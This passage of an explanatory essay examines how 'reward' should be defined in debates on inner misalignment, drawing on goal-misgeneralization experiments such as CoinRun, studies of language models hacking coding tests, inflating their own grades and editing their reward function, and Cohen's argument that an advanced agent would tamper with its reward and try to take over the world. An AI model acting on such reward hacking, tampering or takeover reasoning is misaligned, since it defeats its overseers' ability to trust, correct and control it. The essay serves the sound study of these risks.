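According to Chan, much of the confusion over inner and outer misalignment comes from mixing behavioural and mechanistic definitions. Ngo's test with the original reward function is behavioural, while his next proposal, Framing 2, is mechanistic. Ngo defines a goal as an internal representation of some feature of outcomes that correlates strongly with the policy's own estimates of those outcomes' value. A goal is *final* if the correlation remains when we control for other features, and *instrumental* if it mostly disappears.

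Suppose researchers can read the cleaning robot's value estimates. The robot assigns 10 to a room with all the crumbs in the bin and 0 to a room with all of them in plain view. These estimates don't show whether it values a full bin or a floor that looks empty, so the researchers show it a room with all the crumbs under a rug. If it assigns 10 again, the bin made no difference once the crumbs were out of sight, so binning was only an instrumental goal. If it assigns 0, having the crumbs out of sight isn't enough, and the bin is the better candidate for a final goal.

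Ngo calls a policy misaligned if its final goals correlate poorly with human preferences. Under this definition, a policy without final goals is neither aligned nor misaligned. Reward does not appear in the definition, so none of the four demands arises at this stage. Ngo brings reward back only when he asks whether the misalignment is outer or inner, and he then returns to the question of whether different training rewards could have prevented it.

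The drawback is that we have to find goals inside a network. Ngo's best evidence in 2022 was a DeepMind system that played capture-the-flag in the video game Quake III. It had a neuron that became active when an opponent took the agent's flag. Nobody knew exactly how such representations affected the system's behavior, and Ngo did not know whether the language model GPT-3 estimated the value of different conversational outcomes.

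Collman asked for a mechanistic definition of reward, but Ngo's definition is mechanistic about the goal, and we can have a good account of one without the other. To claim that the two don't match, we only need to be able to identify each separately. For an artificial agent, we can infer the goal from behaviour and read the reward function in the code. For people, any record of reward that doesn't depend on their choices would be enough, even without a precise mechanism. The history of phlogiston also shows the risk of settling on a mechanism too early.

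Byrnes defines both the value function and the reward mechanistically. *The technical alignment problem*, which he last revised in January 2026, discusses future AI systems that choose plans with a learned value function. Such a system is inner-aligned if its value function's estimate for a plan agrees with the reward the plan would eventually bring. When a reader of *Reward Function Design* asked what the reward signal stands for, Byrnes answered that the reward function is whichever function fills a particular slot in the learning algorithm. This definition specifies where reward sits in the algorithm without implying that the trained system cares about it.

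Extending reward to new cases is still difficult, but that difficulty now falls on the value function. A penalty for lying and a penalty for getting caught lying can fit the same history of rewards, yet they give different values to a lie that nobody will discover. If the system carries out its plan, the reward function will produce a number, and learning can use it to correct the value estimate for next time. Byrnes notes that this correction comes too late if the plan is, for example, to smuggle a copy of the system out of the laboratory. He also doesn't want the estimates to be perfect, because a system that predicted every reward correctly would be inclined to tamper with the reward function.

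### One number or many

The disagreement about form becomes easier to resolve once the definitions are on the table. Give the cleaning robot two reward signals, one for crumbs in the bin and one that penalises noise. To add them up we need a weight $w$ for the noise:

$$\text{total} = \text{crumbs} - w \times \text{noise}.$$

| What the robot does | Crumbs in the bin | Noise | Total if $w = 1$ | Total if $w = 0.5$ |
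|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleans fast | 10 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Cleans slowly | 6 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Sweeps crumbs under the rug | 0 | 9 | −9 | −4.5 |

A robot that maximises reward cleans slowly when the weight is 1 and fast when it is 0.5, with the change at $w = 2/3$. We therefore can't say whether a robot that cleans fast is maximising its reward until somebody chooses a weight. Collman's first condition is that we expect the learner to maximise some quantity in the limit. We likewise can't tell whether this condition holds unless we pick one of the signals or combine them.

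We can criticise the robot that hides crumbs under the rug without choosing a weight. It is noisier than the others and puts nothing in the bin, so it comes last for every positive weight. We can also compare what the robot steers towards with what each signal strengthened, without calculating a total. One signal strengthened putting crumbs in the bin and the other strengthened quiet movement, but the robot now hides crumbs noisily. Turner was right that splitting a reward into several signals doesn't remove this kind of mismatch.

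If both signals adjust the same network, the learning algorithm has to combine them into a single change to the network's parameters anyway, which amounts to weighting them. But the weighting can vary between situations, and we can notice the mismatch without knowing the weighting.

However, a description of "what the signals strengthened" goes beyond a list of past episodes. In training, the robot never hid crumbs under a rug, but it also never binned crumbs in a room that had one. To count only the hiding as a departure, we have to describe the training as strengthening "putting crumbs in the bin" rather than "getting crumbs out of sight". So this comparison doesn't need a single number, but it still depends on how the reward extends to new situations.

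### The lollipop eater

Turner's sugar example can test the definitions. In it, a woman who grew up with lollipops turns down chocolate, even though chocolate would activate her sugar circuit more strongly.

| Definition | What happens when we apply it to her |
|---|---|
| Behaviour scored by the original reward function | Her choice scores low, but there is no designer to whom it could be undesirable |
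| Quality of the feedback in training | There is no standard for whether her circuit gave good feedback |
| Main cause of the failure | There is no standard for an incorrect reward |
| Final goals compared with human preferences | Her preferences are human preferences, so there is no obvious mismatch |
| Value estimate compared with eventual reward | She expects less from chocolate than her circuit would deliver, so there is a mismatch |

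The first four definitions fit her badly because they rely on what designers or other people want, and her circuit had no designer. We could leave out what people want and ask only whether her choice scores low on the original reward function. This would be close to what Turner meant, but we would have to treat the circuit's response to chocolate as the standard for her behaviour, which Collman rejected.

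Byrnes's definition of inner alignment fits the lollipop eater better, and he also applies it to people. *Reward Function Design* gives the example of someone who avoids a highly addictive drug. The brain's reward function would score the drug as good, but the person's learned value function scores it as bad and determines what the person does. The example is not quite as clear as he suggests, because a person who expects addiction to bring years of misery may be predicting the total reward correctly, as may someone who refuses to wirehead. The lollipop eater is a simpler case because she is just wrong about how strongly chocolate would activate the circuit.

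It also matters that she can keep learning. Ngo's speculative Framing 3, for systems that receive feedback after deployment, depends on how easily their goals change. If one taste of chocolate would convert her, her present preference reflects only a temporary gap in her experience. If she would still choose lollipops after a hundred pieces, her goal is robust to the feedback. Ngo thinks some human goals, such as the desire to survive, are robust in this way. He doesn't set a threshold between the two cases, and says that for AI the number of corrections matters mainly in relation to how quickly the system could cause a catastrophe.

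Byrnes does not accept Turner's view that the circuit's objective is to maximise its own activation. When asked whether a circuit for sweet tastes wants us to eat sweet food or only to taste it, he says that it is a simple input-output circuit and doesn't want anything. This removes part of the dispute with Collman. We can say that the woman's expectations differ from what her circuit would output without claiming that the circuit has an objective, or that she ought to serve it. That still requires her brain to contain a circuit whose output we can tell apart from her expectations.

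## If the reward is written in code, does it settle what a system learns to pursue?

Unlike reward in a brain, the reward of an artificial agent is given by a programmer's rule that anyone can run, even for a maze the agent has never seen. If claims of inner misalignment are doubtful because reward is vague, they should be least doubtful for these agents. Knowing the reward function exactly helps a great deal in judging an agent's behaviour, but it doesn't settle what the agent will learn to pursue, because of the way learning algorithms use rewards.

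### One step of learning

Suppose the agent stands at a fork and can go left or right. Its policy has a single parameter $\theta$, the strength of its preference for going left:

$$\pi(\text{left}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta}}.$$

At $\theta = 0$ the agent goes left half the time. *Policy-gradient* algorithms adjust such parameters directly. The simplest of them, REINFORCE, makes this change after each attempt:

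$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \times R \times \frac{\partial}{\partial\theta} \log \pi(\text{action taken}).$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the steps, and $R$ is the reward (in longer episodes, the return). The last factor is the direction that makes the action just taken more likely. It equals $1 - \pi(\text{left})$ if the agent went left and $-\pi(\text{left})$ if it went right.

With $\alpha = 0.1$, an agent that goes left and gets a reward of 10 changes its parameter by $0.1 \times 10 \times 0.5 = 0.5$. The probability of going left rises from 0.5 to 0.62. With a reward of 1 it would have risen only to 0.51, and with a reward of 0 it would not have changed. The reward multiplies a change whose direction comes from the policy and the action.

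The code could assign the path on the right a reward of 1,000 or −1,000, and $\theta$ would still change by 0.5 in this step, because the formula contains only the reward for the action taken.

Over many attempts, however, the average change is

$$\alpha \times \pi(\text{left}) \times \pi(\text{right}) \times (R_{\text{left}} - R_{\text{right}}),$$

which always favours the path with the higher reward. So it is fair to describe the training process as climbing towards higher expected reward. If the path on the right brings 1,000, a single visit is enough to make the agent go right almost every time. But the visit has to happen. An agent that goes right once in 1,000 attempts has about a 61% chance of not going there at all in 500 attempts, even if its preference for left grows no stronger in the meantime.

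A real policy has many parameters, and a change made in one situation affects what the agent does in others. In a new version of the red-door example, the agent's preference for a path is the sum of two terms, one for a door and one for the colour red. Each term has a weight that starts at 0, and the learning rate is still 0.1. The agent goes left, reaches a red door and gets a reward of 10. We then put the agent at a new fork, with a blue door on one side and a red object on the other.

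| Strength of the network's response to red, relative to doors | New weight for doors | New weight for red | Chance of choosing the blue door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as strong | 0.5 | 0.25 | 59% |
| Equally strong | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Twice as strong | 0.5 | 1 | 18% |

In the last row, the red object attracts the agent with a strength of $1 \times 2 = 2$, compared with 0.5 for the door. The reward, the agent's action and the learning algorithm are the same in all three rows. Only the network's sensitivity to colour differs, and this determines whether the agent mostly heads for doors or for red things. This is a small example of inductive bias.

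### What convergence guarantees assume

Collman wanted to speak of inner misalignment only if we expect the learner to maximise the quantity in question in the limit. Mathematicians have proved results of this kind. A well-known one concerns Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table with an estimated return for every action in every state. Its estimates converge on the correct ones if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and the learning rates for each entry in the table satisfy

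$$\sum_t \alpha_t = \infty, \qquad \sum_t \alpha_t^2 < \infty.$$

The first condition keeps the steps large enough to overcome any initial error, and the second makes them shrink fast enough for random fluctuations to average out.

Another algorithm, value iteration, needs no exploration because it starts with a complete map of the environment and its rewards. It repeatedly passes the value of each state back to the neighbouring states. Suppose a hidden door gives a reward of 1,000 on the twentieth move, while an ordinary door next to the agent gives 10. With a discount rate of 0.9, the hidden door is worth $1{,}000 \times 0.9^{19} \approx 135$ at the start, so value iteration sends the agent there. An agent without a map that chose at random at twenty two-way forks would find the hidden door about once in a million episodes.

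Turner uses a similar example in his July 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. If an extremely rewarding drug existed on the other side of the world, value iteration would make you travel there to take it. People aren't compelled to do this, because they don't learn this way. He adds that an AI system that tried every action at least once in the real world would quickly destroy itself, so developers will not train general agents like that. Large systems also use neural networks instead of tables, and the guarantees for networks are usually weaker. A policy-gradient algorithm may settle on a policy that no small change would improve, even though a very different policy would get far more reward.

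Language models sometimes fail to find available rewards. *Investigating reward hacking*, a report from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, or ways to score without properly solving the problem. Under reinforcement learning, Qwen models learned to use the exploits very slowly unless the researchers explicitly asked them to look for some. Poor exploration is one possible explanation. EleutherAI suspected another, which is that Qwen models that learn to cheat on one problem tend not to cheat on others. In either case, the rewards in the code were a poor guide to what the models learned in the time available.

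Hardly any modern AI system comes with the guarantee that Collman's first condition may require. But even a guarantee would not rule out inner misalignment, because an agent that seeks red things already earns the highest possible return in mazes with red doors. To distinguish it from an agent that seeks doors, we need to move it to a maze where the red things and the doors are in different places.

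### Coins, cheese and keys

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lauro Langosco and colleagues did this with trained agents and described the results as the first demonstrations of the problem. They used simple video games that generate new levels automatically, so that an agent can't succeed by memorising moves. In one, CoinRun, the agent starts on the left and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin brings a reward of 10, and nothing else is rewarded. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

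They obtained similar results in three other set-ups:

| Game | What brought reward in training | What changed in the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Reaching the coin, always at the right-hand end | The coin could be anywhere | Ran to the right-hand end |
| Maze with cheese | Reaching the cheese, always in the top right corner | The cheese could be anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
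| Maze with a line | Reaching a yellow diagonal line | A red line and a yellow gem replaced it | Usually went to the yellow gem |
| Keys and chests | Opening chests, with keys scarce | Keys were plentiful and chests scarce | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

In the maze with a line, the agent chose the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, not counting those in which the red line blocked the way. The experiment repeats the calculation with doors and colours on a real network. The rewards in training fitted shape and colour equally well, and the network learned to choose mostly by colour.

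The experiment with keys shows a different mechanism. Each key opens one chest, and in training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless, and the time spent fetching them lowered the discounted return. The agent fetched them anyway, and occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to collect the pictures of keys in its inventory display. Langosco and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to collect keys because keys appear more often than rewards and are therefore easier to learn from.

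It is harder to say exactly what the CoinRun agent was pursuing. Its goal may have been to move right, or to reach the tall wall at the end of the level. The learning algorithm had trained two components together, a policy (the *actor*) and a value function (the *critic*) that the algorithm uses to judge how well the actor is doing. To test what the agent was pursuing, the researchers made the wall permeable. In all 114 trials in which the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept moving right, yet the critic gave its highest values just before the wall. In a separate test with 950 images, the critic's values were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin had no discernible effect. One reward function had thus produced two components that favoured different things, and neither favoured the coin.

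These experiments also provide an answer to what counts as competent behaviour, a question that troubled readers of Ngo's essay. In a small grid world, Langosco and colleagues calculated how likely an agent's path would be if it were heading for a particular square and if it had no goal. They calculated a probability of 0.9999 that an agent that walked to the old location of its goal was goal-directed, and 0.07 for an agent that had merely memorised its moves and got stuck when it started somewhere else. The method needs a list of possible goals, here one for every accessible square. They concede that useful lists are hard to draw up in general and that the calculation soon becomes unmanageable in larger environments.

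Changing the training levels helped a great deal in CoinRun. When just 2% of the levels had randomly placed coins, the agent was much more likely to go for the coin. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over only the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. Changing the levels helped less in the maze with cheese, where Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the corner. The agent kept relying on location until that region was quite large.

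The learning algorithm can make a difference too. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a standard agent that trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end. A second agent, with an algorithm designed to extend concepts to new cases, trained on the same kind of level and then continued to learn, without reward information, on levels with the coin elsewhere. It learned to pursue the coin. The comparison doesn't isolate the algorithm, because only the second agent saw the new levels, but whatever it gained from them did not come from additional rewards.

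### Honest answers and a dishonest habit

The CoinRun agent failed when the levels changed. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) looked for a failure without such a change. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, simple programming problems that each came with several tests, one of them wrong. In one problem, the program had to find the smallest of three numbers, but a test expected 20 for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. A program can pass such a test only by treating its inputs as a special case, which counted as a hack.

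The procedure had three steps:

1. Azarbal and colleagues instructed the model to pass the tests even if it had to hack, and collected its answers.
2. They removed all the hacks.
3. They trained the model on the remaining answers without the instruction.

Azarbal and colleagues report that the model hacked 28% of the time in the first step. To get enough honest answers, they sampled ten answers per problem. They used another language model to identify the hacks, then checked its work by hand and removed two or three hacks it had missed. This left 146 examples, each with an honest final answer. We can think of the filter as a reward of 1 for honest answers and 0 for hacks.

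On new problems of the same kind, the trained model hacked significantly more often than it had before training. Training on honest answers with the instruction to hack kept in place made it hack less often. Training on honest answers without the instruction led to nearly as much hacking as standard training on only hacks. As one reader objected, this comparison is less striking than it sounds, because the standard training kept the instruction. A model trained that way may mainly learn to follow instructions.

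The likely explanation is the reasoning the model wrote before each answer. In half of the 146 examples, the model mentioned the tests. In 32% it stated an intention to pass them, and in 20% it noted that a test was wrong. In the smallest-number problem, it considered building a workaround for the incorrect test before it wrote a correct program. Training reinforced the whole text, including the thought of a workaround. The model would have had such thoughts less often without the instruction, so the examples taught it to think about hacking where it previously would not have.

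The labels were perfect if the task was to reward only honest programs. If good feedback also has to reward the right reasons, one of the standards Shah considered, a filter that let this reasoning through was faulty. A different reader separated two claims that the experiment might support. One is that training on a line of written reasoning makes that reasoning more common. The other is that training strengthens whatever hidden computation produced an answer, whether or not the model writes it down. The experiment is good evidence for the first claim but provides little evidence about the second. Training on the programs alone would help to separate them, and Azarbal agreed that this would be a valuable follow-up.

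The effect also depends on the model. After training on the same examples, GPT-4o hacked more often, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked a lot to begin with, hacked less often. All three hacked more than they did after standard training on honest answers. Azarbal and colleagues tested only one kind of programming task and a multiple-choice variant of it, and they think a mismatch between instructions is almost certainly not why leading commercial models hack today. Their result still shows that a developer can grade every final answer correctly, on the same kind of problem the system will face later, and strengthen the behaviour the grades were meant to prevent.

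Training without any reward can have effects of this kind. In a 2025 experiment, researchers at the AI company Anthropic found that further training on synthetic documents changed how often models hacked. Most of the change came within the first 64 training steps, but those steps covered about 59 million tokens (words or parts of words), and the researchers list the large volume of text as a key limitation. Developers who want to predict a model's behaviour from its rewards therefore also need to know what text it was trained on beforehand.

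### Do trained agents aim at reward?

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner develops the position he took against Collman. He calls an agent a *reward optimiser* if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without reward. For example, it would choose the reward for eating pizza, with no pizza, over eating pizza with no reward. He argues that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will generally not care mainly about reward in this sense. He also thinks a reward function is best understood as a schedule for strengthening some of the computations inside an agent, rather than as a statement of how good different outcomes are.

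Turner imagines somebody who presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led up to it, which are mostly about trash and bins. According to Turner, if the robot later works out that it could press the button itself, this gives it no reason to do so, because no press has ever strengthened a thought about the button. A robot that cares about clearing away trash even has a reason not to press the button, since doing so would train it to press buttons instead of clearing away trash.

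Turner argues that training gives reward optimisers no advantage, even though it selects for agents that earn a lot of reward. In Turner's view, it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, such as reaching red things in the mazes with red doors.

The one-step calculation supports Turner on this point, but it also shows how an agent could come to seek reward. If the network already has a feature that responds to the prospect of reward, a reward of 10 increases that feature's weight along with the weights for doors and redness. Turner accepts this, and says that someone who eats pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be comes to care more about reward. He adds that when an agent trains on many different tasks, all of them may strengthen its thoughts about reward, whereas only mazes strengthen its thoughts about mazes.

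So a lot depends on whether the agent has such thoughts when training begins. In 2022, Turner assumed that these thoughts would come late, as they do in people, who value their friends long before they hear about the brain's reward system. But language models are trained on text about reward before their reinforcement learning starts. Turner has since withdrawn this part of his argument and now considers reward optimisers more likely than he did. He still does not expect reinforcement learning to produce one spontaneously.

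Ngo answered that he had changed his own mind in a similar way, but that Turner had stated the point far too strongly. He thought fewer people were making the mistake than Turner believed. People who reason from the premise that agents optimise reward may mean something compatible with Turner's insight, so Ngo advised Turner to check what they mean before declaring all such reasoning suspect.

A later episode partly supports both of them. Turner reports that Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio said in a talk that reinforcement learning produces agents that maximise reward, and was incredulous when Turner disagreed. A reader suggested that they had misunderstood each other. Bengio might have meant that the training process searches for a policy with high reward, which is true, while Turner was denying that the resulting policy aims at reward. Turner was fairly sure that Bengio had been talking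 about trained policies, but added that Bengio later seemed to back down.

### Planning and learning inside a policy

In September 2023 Turner added a note that limits the essay to *model-free* policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO, the algorithm used in the CoinRun experiments. A model-free method adjusts the policy without predicting the results of possible actions. A *model-based* agent makes such predictions and uses them to choose between plans. AlphaZero, a program that plays Go and chess, looks ahead through possible moves and at each step favours the one with the highest total of estimated value and a bonus for moves it has rarely considered. Such a program can fairly be said to aim at winning, which is what its reward measures.

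But a planner of this kind aims at *predicted* reward. In Go, the rules determine who has won, so the program can recognise a win in any position it imagines. The CoinRun critic instead had to learn its values from experience, and it learned to value the wall. A planner using that critic would go to the wall and stop there, even with a coin in full view. Planning makes it more plausible that an agent pursues something like reward, but it does not guarantee that the reward it predicts matches the reward in the code.

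Critics have also questioned the limitation itself, since a model-free algorithm can produce a policy that has its own way of learning. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two levers, a good one that pays out 80% of the time and a bad one that pays out 20% of the time. If the good lever is on the left during training, a simple network that receives no input learns to pull the left lever. If somebody swaps the levers after training, the network keeps pulling the left one forever.

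Another network has a memory and sees its recent rewards, and the levers are swapped from time to time during training. The best policy is to keep track of how likely it is that a swap has just happened. Suppose that chance is 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. The left lever is four times as likely to fail after a swap as before it, so each failure multiplies the odds by 4. After three failures in a row the odds are 64 to 99 and the network should stay with the left lever, but a fourth failure raises them to 256 to 99 and it should switch. A network that has learned this policy will switch levers without further changes to its parameters.

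REINFORCE can train such a network even though the algorithm contains no model of the levers. So we can't safely infer that a simple learning algorithm will produce an equally simple policy. Hubinger and colleagues made a similar point when they distinguished the base optimiser from the mesa-optimiser.

It is less clear whether the network is a reward optimiser in Turner's sense. With the levers, the only task is to get the reward, so we can't see whether the agent would prefer the reward to some other task goal. We would have to separate the two, for example by showing the network false rewards. If it followed the false rewards, we would know that it responds to the numbers in its input. Those numbers always matched the ones the learning algorithm used during training, but the two are distinct. Even with all the code available, we still have to ask which one counts as the reward.

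Language models can also adapt within a single conversation. In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, researchers had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini reflect repeatedly on their attempts at a task, without any training on a series of such tasks. Both models sometimes turned to *specification gaming*, which means satisfying the wording of a task in a way its designers did not intend. The paper also cites earlier work in which reinforcement learning on tasks that could be gamed led some models to edit their own reward function. That is closer to what Turner doubted, although he would still ask why they did it. A model may edit its reward function because it is pursuing a higher reward, or as another way to complete the task.

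### Verdicts and predictions

In most of these cases, the code clearly determines the reward. The CoinRun agent that runs past a coin in the middle of a level gets 0 when it could have had 10, and nobody needs to guess what the designers would have said about coins in unusual places. The same is true of the cheese and the chests. Under Ngo's behavioural definition, these are cases of inner misalignment, and the four demands cause none of the trouble they caused with the lollipop eater.

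Even a reward function that is written in code and exact about every case it covers may not cover a new one. In the maze with a line, training rewarded the agent for reaching a yellow line, and the test contained only a red line and a yellow gem. Langosco and colleagues call the agent's choice goal misgeneralisation *if* its task was to collect lines and not gems. The training rewards fit both descriptions, and a rule that mentions only yellow lines gives no reason to prefer either object, so the researchers had to add something about what they wanted. In such cases, Collman's question about what the agent should have learned arises again.

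Knowing the reward function isn't enough to predict the learned goal. In CoinRun, two agents received the same reward, 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else. One learned to run past coins, while the other, trained with a few randomly placed coins, learned to collect them. Predicting this difference would have required knowing which levels each agent trained on and how readily its network picks up positions and colours compared with coins.

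## What counts as the reward when a language model is trained?

In CoinRun, a single rule set the reward, which was 10 for reaching the coin. Language models go through several kinds of training, each with its own signal, and the number a grader assigns is often not the number used to update the network. Someone who claims that a language model seeks reward could mean any of these signals, or something less definite, such as the grader's approval.

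### From the next word to a rescaled score

Training begins with *pretraining*, in which the model predicts each next token in a large body of text. Its loss on each prediction is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39 and 0.5 gives 0.69, and the algorithm adjusts the network to make the losses smaller. We could call a small loss a reward. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen, an AI safety researcher, accepts this as long as we imagine an agent that cares only about the very next reward. But the model's guesses don't affect which text comes next, so such an agent would have nothing to explore or plan.

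Developers then often collect human judgements. A person reads two answers and picks the better one. From many such choices, developers train a second network, the *preference model* or *reward model*, which gives each answer a score $r$. The difference between two scores predicts which answer a person would pick:

$$P(\text{A over B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

Scores of 3 and 2 mean a 73% chance that the person picks A, and so do scores of 103 and 102, because only the difference between the scores matters. The preference model can score any text, including text that no person has judged, but it learned to do so from a limited set of comparisons. If the more accurate answer in those comparisons was always the longer one, the preference model may have learned to score text by its length, much as the maze agent learned to seek red things. In that case, the person's opinion and the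 preference model's score are two different candidates for the reward.

For mathematics and programming, a program can grade the model's output. It compares the final answer with the correct one or runs the code against tests, and gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. In *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*, an essay on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Anders and Alex list passing tests, efficient answers and the approval of reward models as things that training may reward.

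A grader can also combine several methods. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), a model learns to correct or retract claims. An illegible or badly formatted correction gets −0.2, and an insubstantial one gets 0. For most others, a small classifier called a probe predicts a reward, which the researchers clip to between 0.1 and 0.95. If the correction fails a stricter judge, they cap the reward at 0.65. A correction that the probe scores at 0.98 can therefore earn 0.95 or 0.65, depending on the stricter judge. The researchers then rescale the rewards before the model learns from them.

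Developers often add a penalty for drifting away from an earlier version of the model, because long training on a preference model's score can produce strange text that happens to score well. If $\pi$ is the current model and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ the earlier one, the total for an answer is

$$\text{total} = \text{score} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(\text{answer})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\text{answer})}.$$

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and an answer scores 2.0, but the current model is 150 times as likely to give it as the earlier model was. The penalty is about 0.5, which leaves a total of about 1.5. An answer that scores 1.8 and that both models are equally likely to give has no penalty, so its total is higher. The total also changes as the model changes, even if the prompt, the answer and the score stay the same, so it is not a fixed rule like the reward function in the maze.

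The last step in many current training runs is to rescale the grades within a group. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average grade from each attempt's grade and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the grades vary:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{average}}{\text{standard deviation}}.$$

If two of eight attempts pass the tests, the average grade is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. A passing attempt gets $0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73$ and a failing one gets $-0.25 / 0.433 = -0.58$. The learning algorithm multiplies its adjustments by these numbers, not by the grades.

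| Attempts that pass, out of 8 | Number for a pass (grade 1) | Number for a failure (grade 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 6 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A grade of 0 here makes the failed attempt less likely, unlike a reward of 0 in the simple update at the fork. A grade of 1 has no effect if every attempt earned it. Changing the grade for a pass from 1 to 10 would leave the table unchanged.

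If reward means the number that strengthens or weakens behaviour, it is the rescaled number. But a model that sought a high rescaled number for one attempt would aim for the other seven to fail, whereas people who worry about reward-seeking models usually mean a model that aims for all eight to pass.

### Training without a reward model

Some developers do without a preference model and train the language model directly on people's choices. The best-known method, *direct preference optimisation*, relies on a piece of algebra. For a given score and drift penalty, the policy with the highest expected total multiplies the old probability of each answer $y$ by a factor that grows with its score:

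$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

We can solve this for the score:

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)} + c.$$

The constant $c$ is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels when we compare two answers. Developers can therefore replace the scores in the formula for people's choices with the language model's own probabilities. They then adjust the model until the formula fits the choices, without using a separate network to produce scores. With $\beta = 0.1$, if the preferred answer has become twice as likely as before and the rejected one half as likely, their implied scores differ by $0.1 \times (0.69 + 0.69) = 0.14$.

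We calculate the implied score from what the model does, so every model, however badly it behaves, is the best possible policy for its own implied score and drift penalty. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the implied score as something the model is trying to maximise. Collman's in-the-moment reward was empty for the same reason. The people's choices don't depend on what the trained model does, so we can still ask whether the model has learned what they were choosing for.

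### The number or what it measures

The word "reward" is also ambiguous because a grade, wherever it comes from, must physically reach the learning algorithm. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) separates the *intended* reward, which is the true quality of an answer, from the *implemented* reward, which is what the model receives. In its example, a model grades its own answer and receives that grade as its reward. An honest grade for an answer worth 0.6 brings a reward of 0.6, but the model could get 1 by writing nonsense and grading it 1. The paper reports that models did inflate their grades. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) treats the implemented reward function as a program in the world, and an agent might have an incentive to tamper with the reward by changing the program's code or output (*reward tampering*).

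*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably tamper with its reward even if its designers had measured exactly the right thing. In the interview, Cohen explains the argument with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives it as reward.

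An agent with a long record of rewards can explain it in two ways. The reward is either the number on the box or the number the camera sees. Both explanations fit the record as long as nothing has come between the box and the camera. The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera when the box shows 0.4. It receives a reward of 1, which refutes the first explanation. No test can refute the second, which is why Cohen and colleagues write that the agent can "never disambiguate the message from the referent".

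An agent that adopts the second explanation and maximises reward over a long period no longer has a reason to improve the world. Its best plan is to control what the camera sees and stop anyone from interfering. According to Cohen, a modest version of this plan would fail because people would notice and switch the agent off, so he expects the agent would try to take over the world if it could.

As Cohen and colleagues say themselves, the conclusion holds only given certain assumptions. Cohen goes through six in Hear This Idea:

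1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as people would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, and so runs a test when the answer is worth more than the test costs.
3. It does not start with an overwhelming bias towards the explanation its designers intended.
4. Tests are cheap.
5. Some of the actions open to it would give it lasting control over its reward.
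6. It can beat less capable opponents, such as people, in any contest that can be won.

Cohen gives examples where some of these assumptions fail. For a program that plays chess, the hypothesis "I am rewarded for winning" is far simpler than one about a computer on Earth that registers wins, so assumption 3 fails. If an agent cares only about the next few rewards, a test would take up too much of that period, so assumption 4 fails. He has also proposed sealing an agent in a room with the person who rewards it, and having it care only about rewards it gets before the door opens. If the engineering works, the agent can't affect the outside world before then, so assumption 5 fails.

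An interviewer asked whether designers could teach the agent the difference by holding up paper during training and signalling that these rewards don't count. Cohen replied that the signal also has to reach the agent, perhaps from a button. The second explanation then becomes "the number the camera sees, unless someone has pressed the button", which again fits everything the agent has observed. This explanation is slightly more complicated than before, and Cohen thought it worth investigating whether many such additions could make it too complicated for an agent ever to consider.

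Turner's claim that trained agents do not aim at reward is a more serious objection. An agent might hold up the paper, learn exactly where its reward comes from and not care, like a person who refuses to wirehead. The agent learns from the test which explanation of its reward is true, but this affects what it pursues only if it was already pursuing reward, whatever that turned out to be.

Cohen answers that an agent that has to master a series of unfamiliar video games must treat something it observes, such as the score on the screen, as evidence about what it should do. It can then interfere with that observation. He also doubts that an agent could earn far more reward than any person without trying to. He would describe a chess program that "just wants to win" as having an enormous bias towards one explanation of its reward. He finds this wording more useful because it leads designers to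 ask where such a bias would come from.

In CoinRun, at least, nobody arranged the bias, and the agent settled on the right-hand end without testing anything. Cohen considers such premature certainty irrational and expects it to limit what an agent can do. He may be right about agents that keep learning in new surroundings. But then the argument applies to agents that have already overcome the kind of failure seen in the maze and CoinRun, and it's unclear how soon or how completely training will produce such agents.

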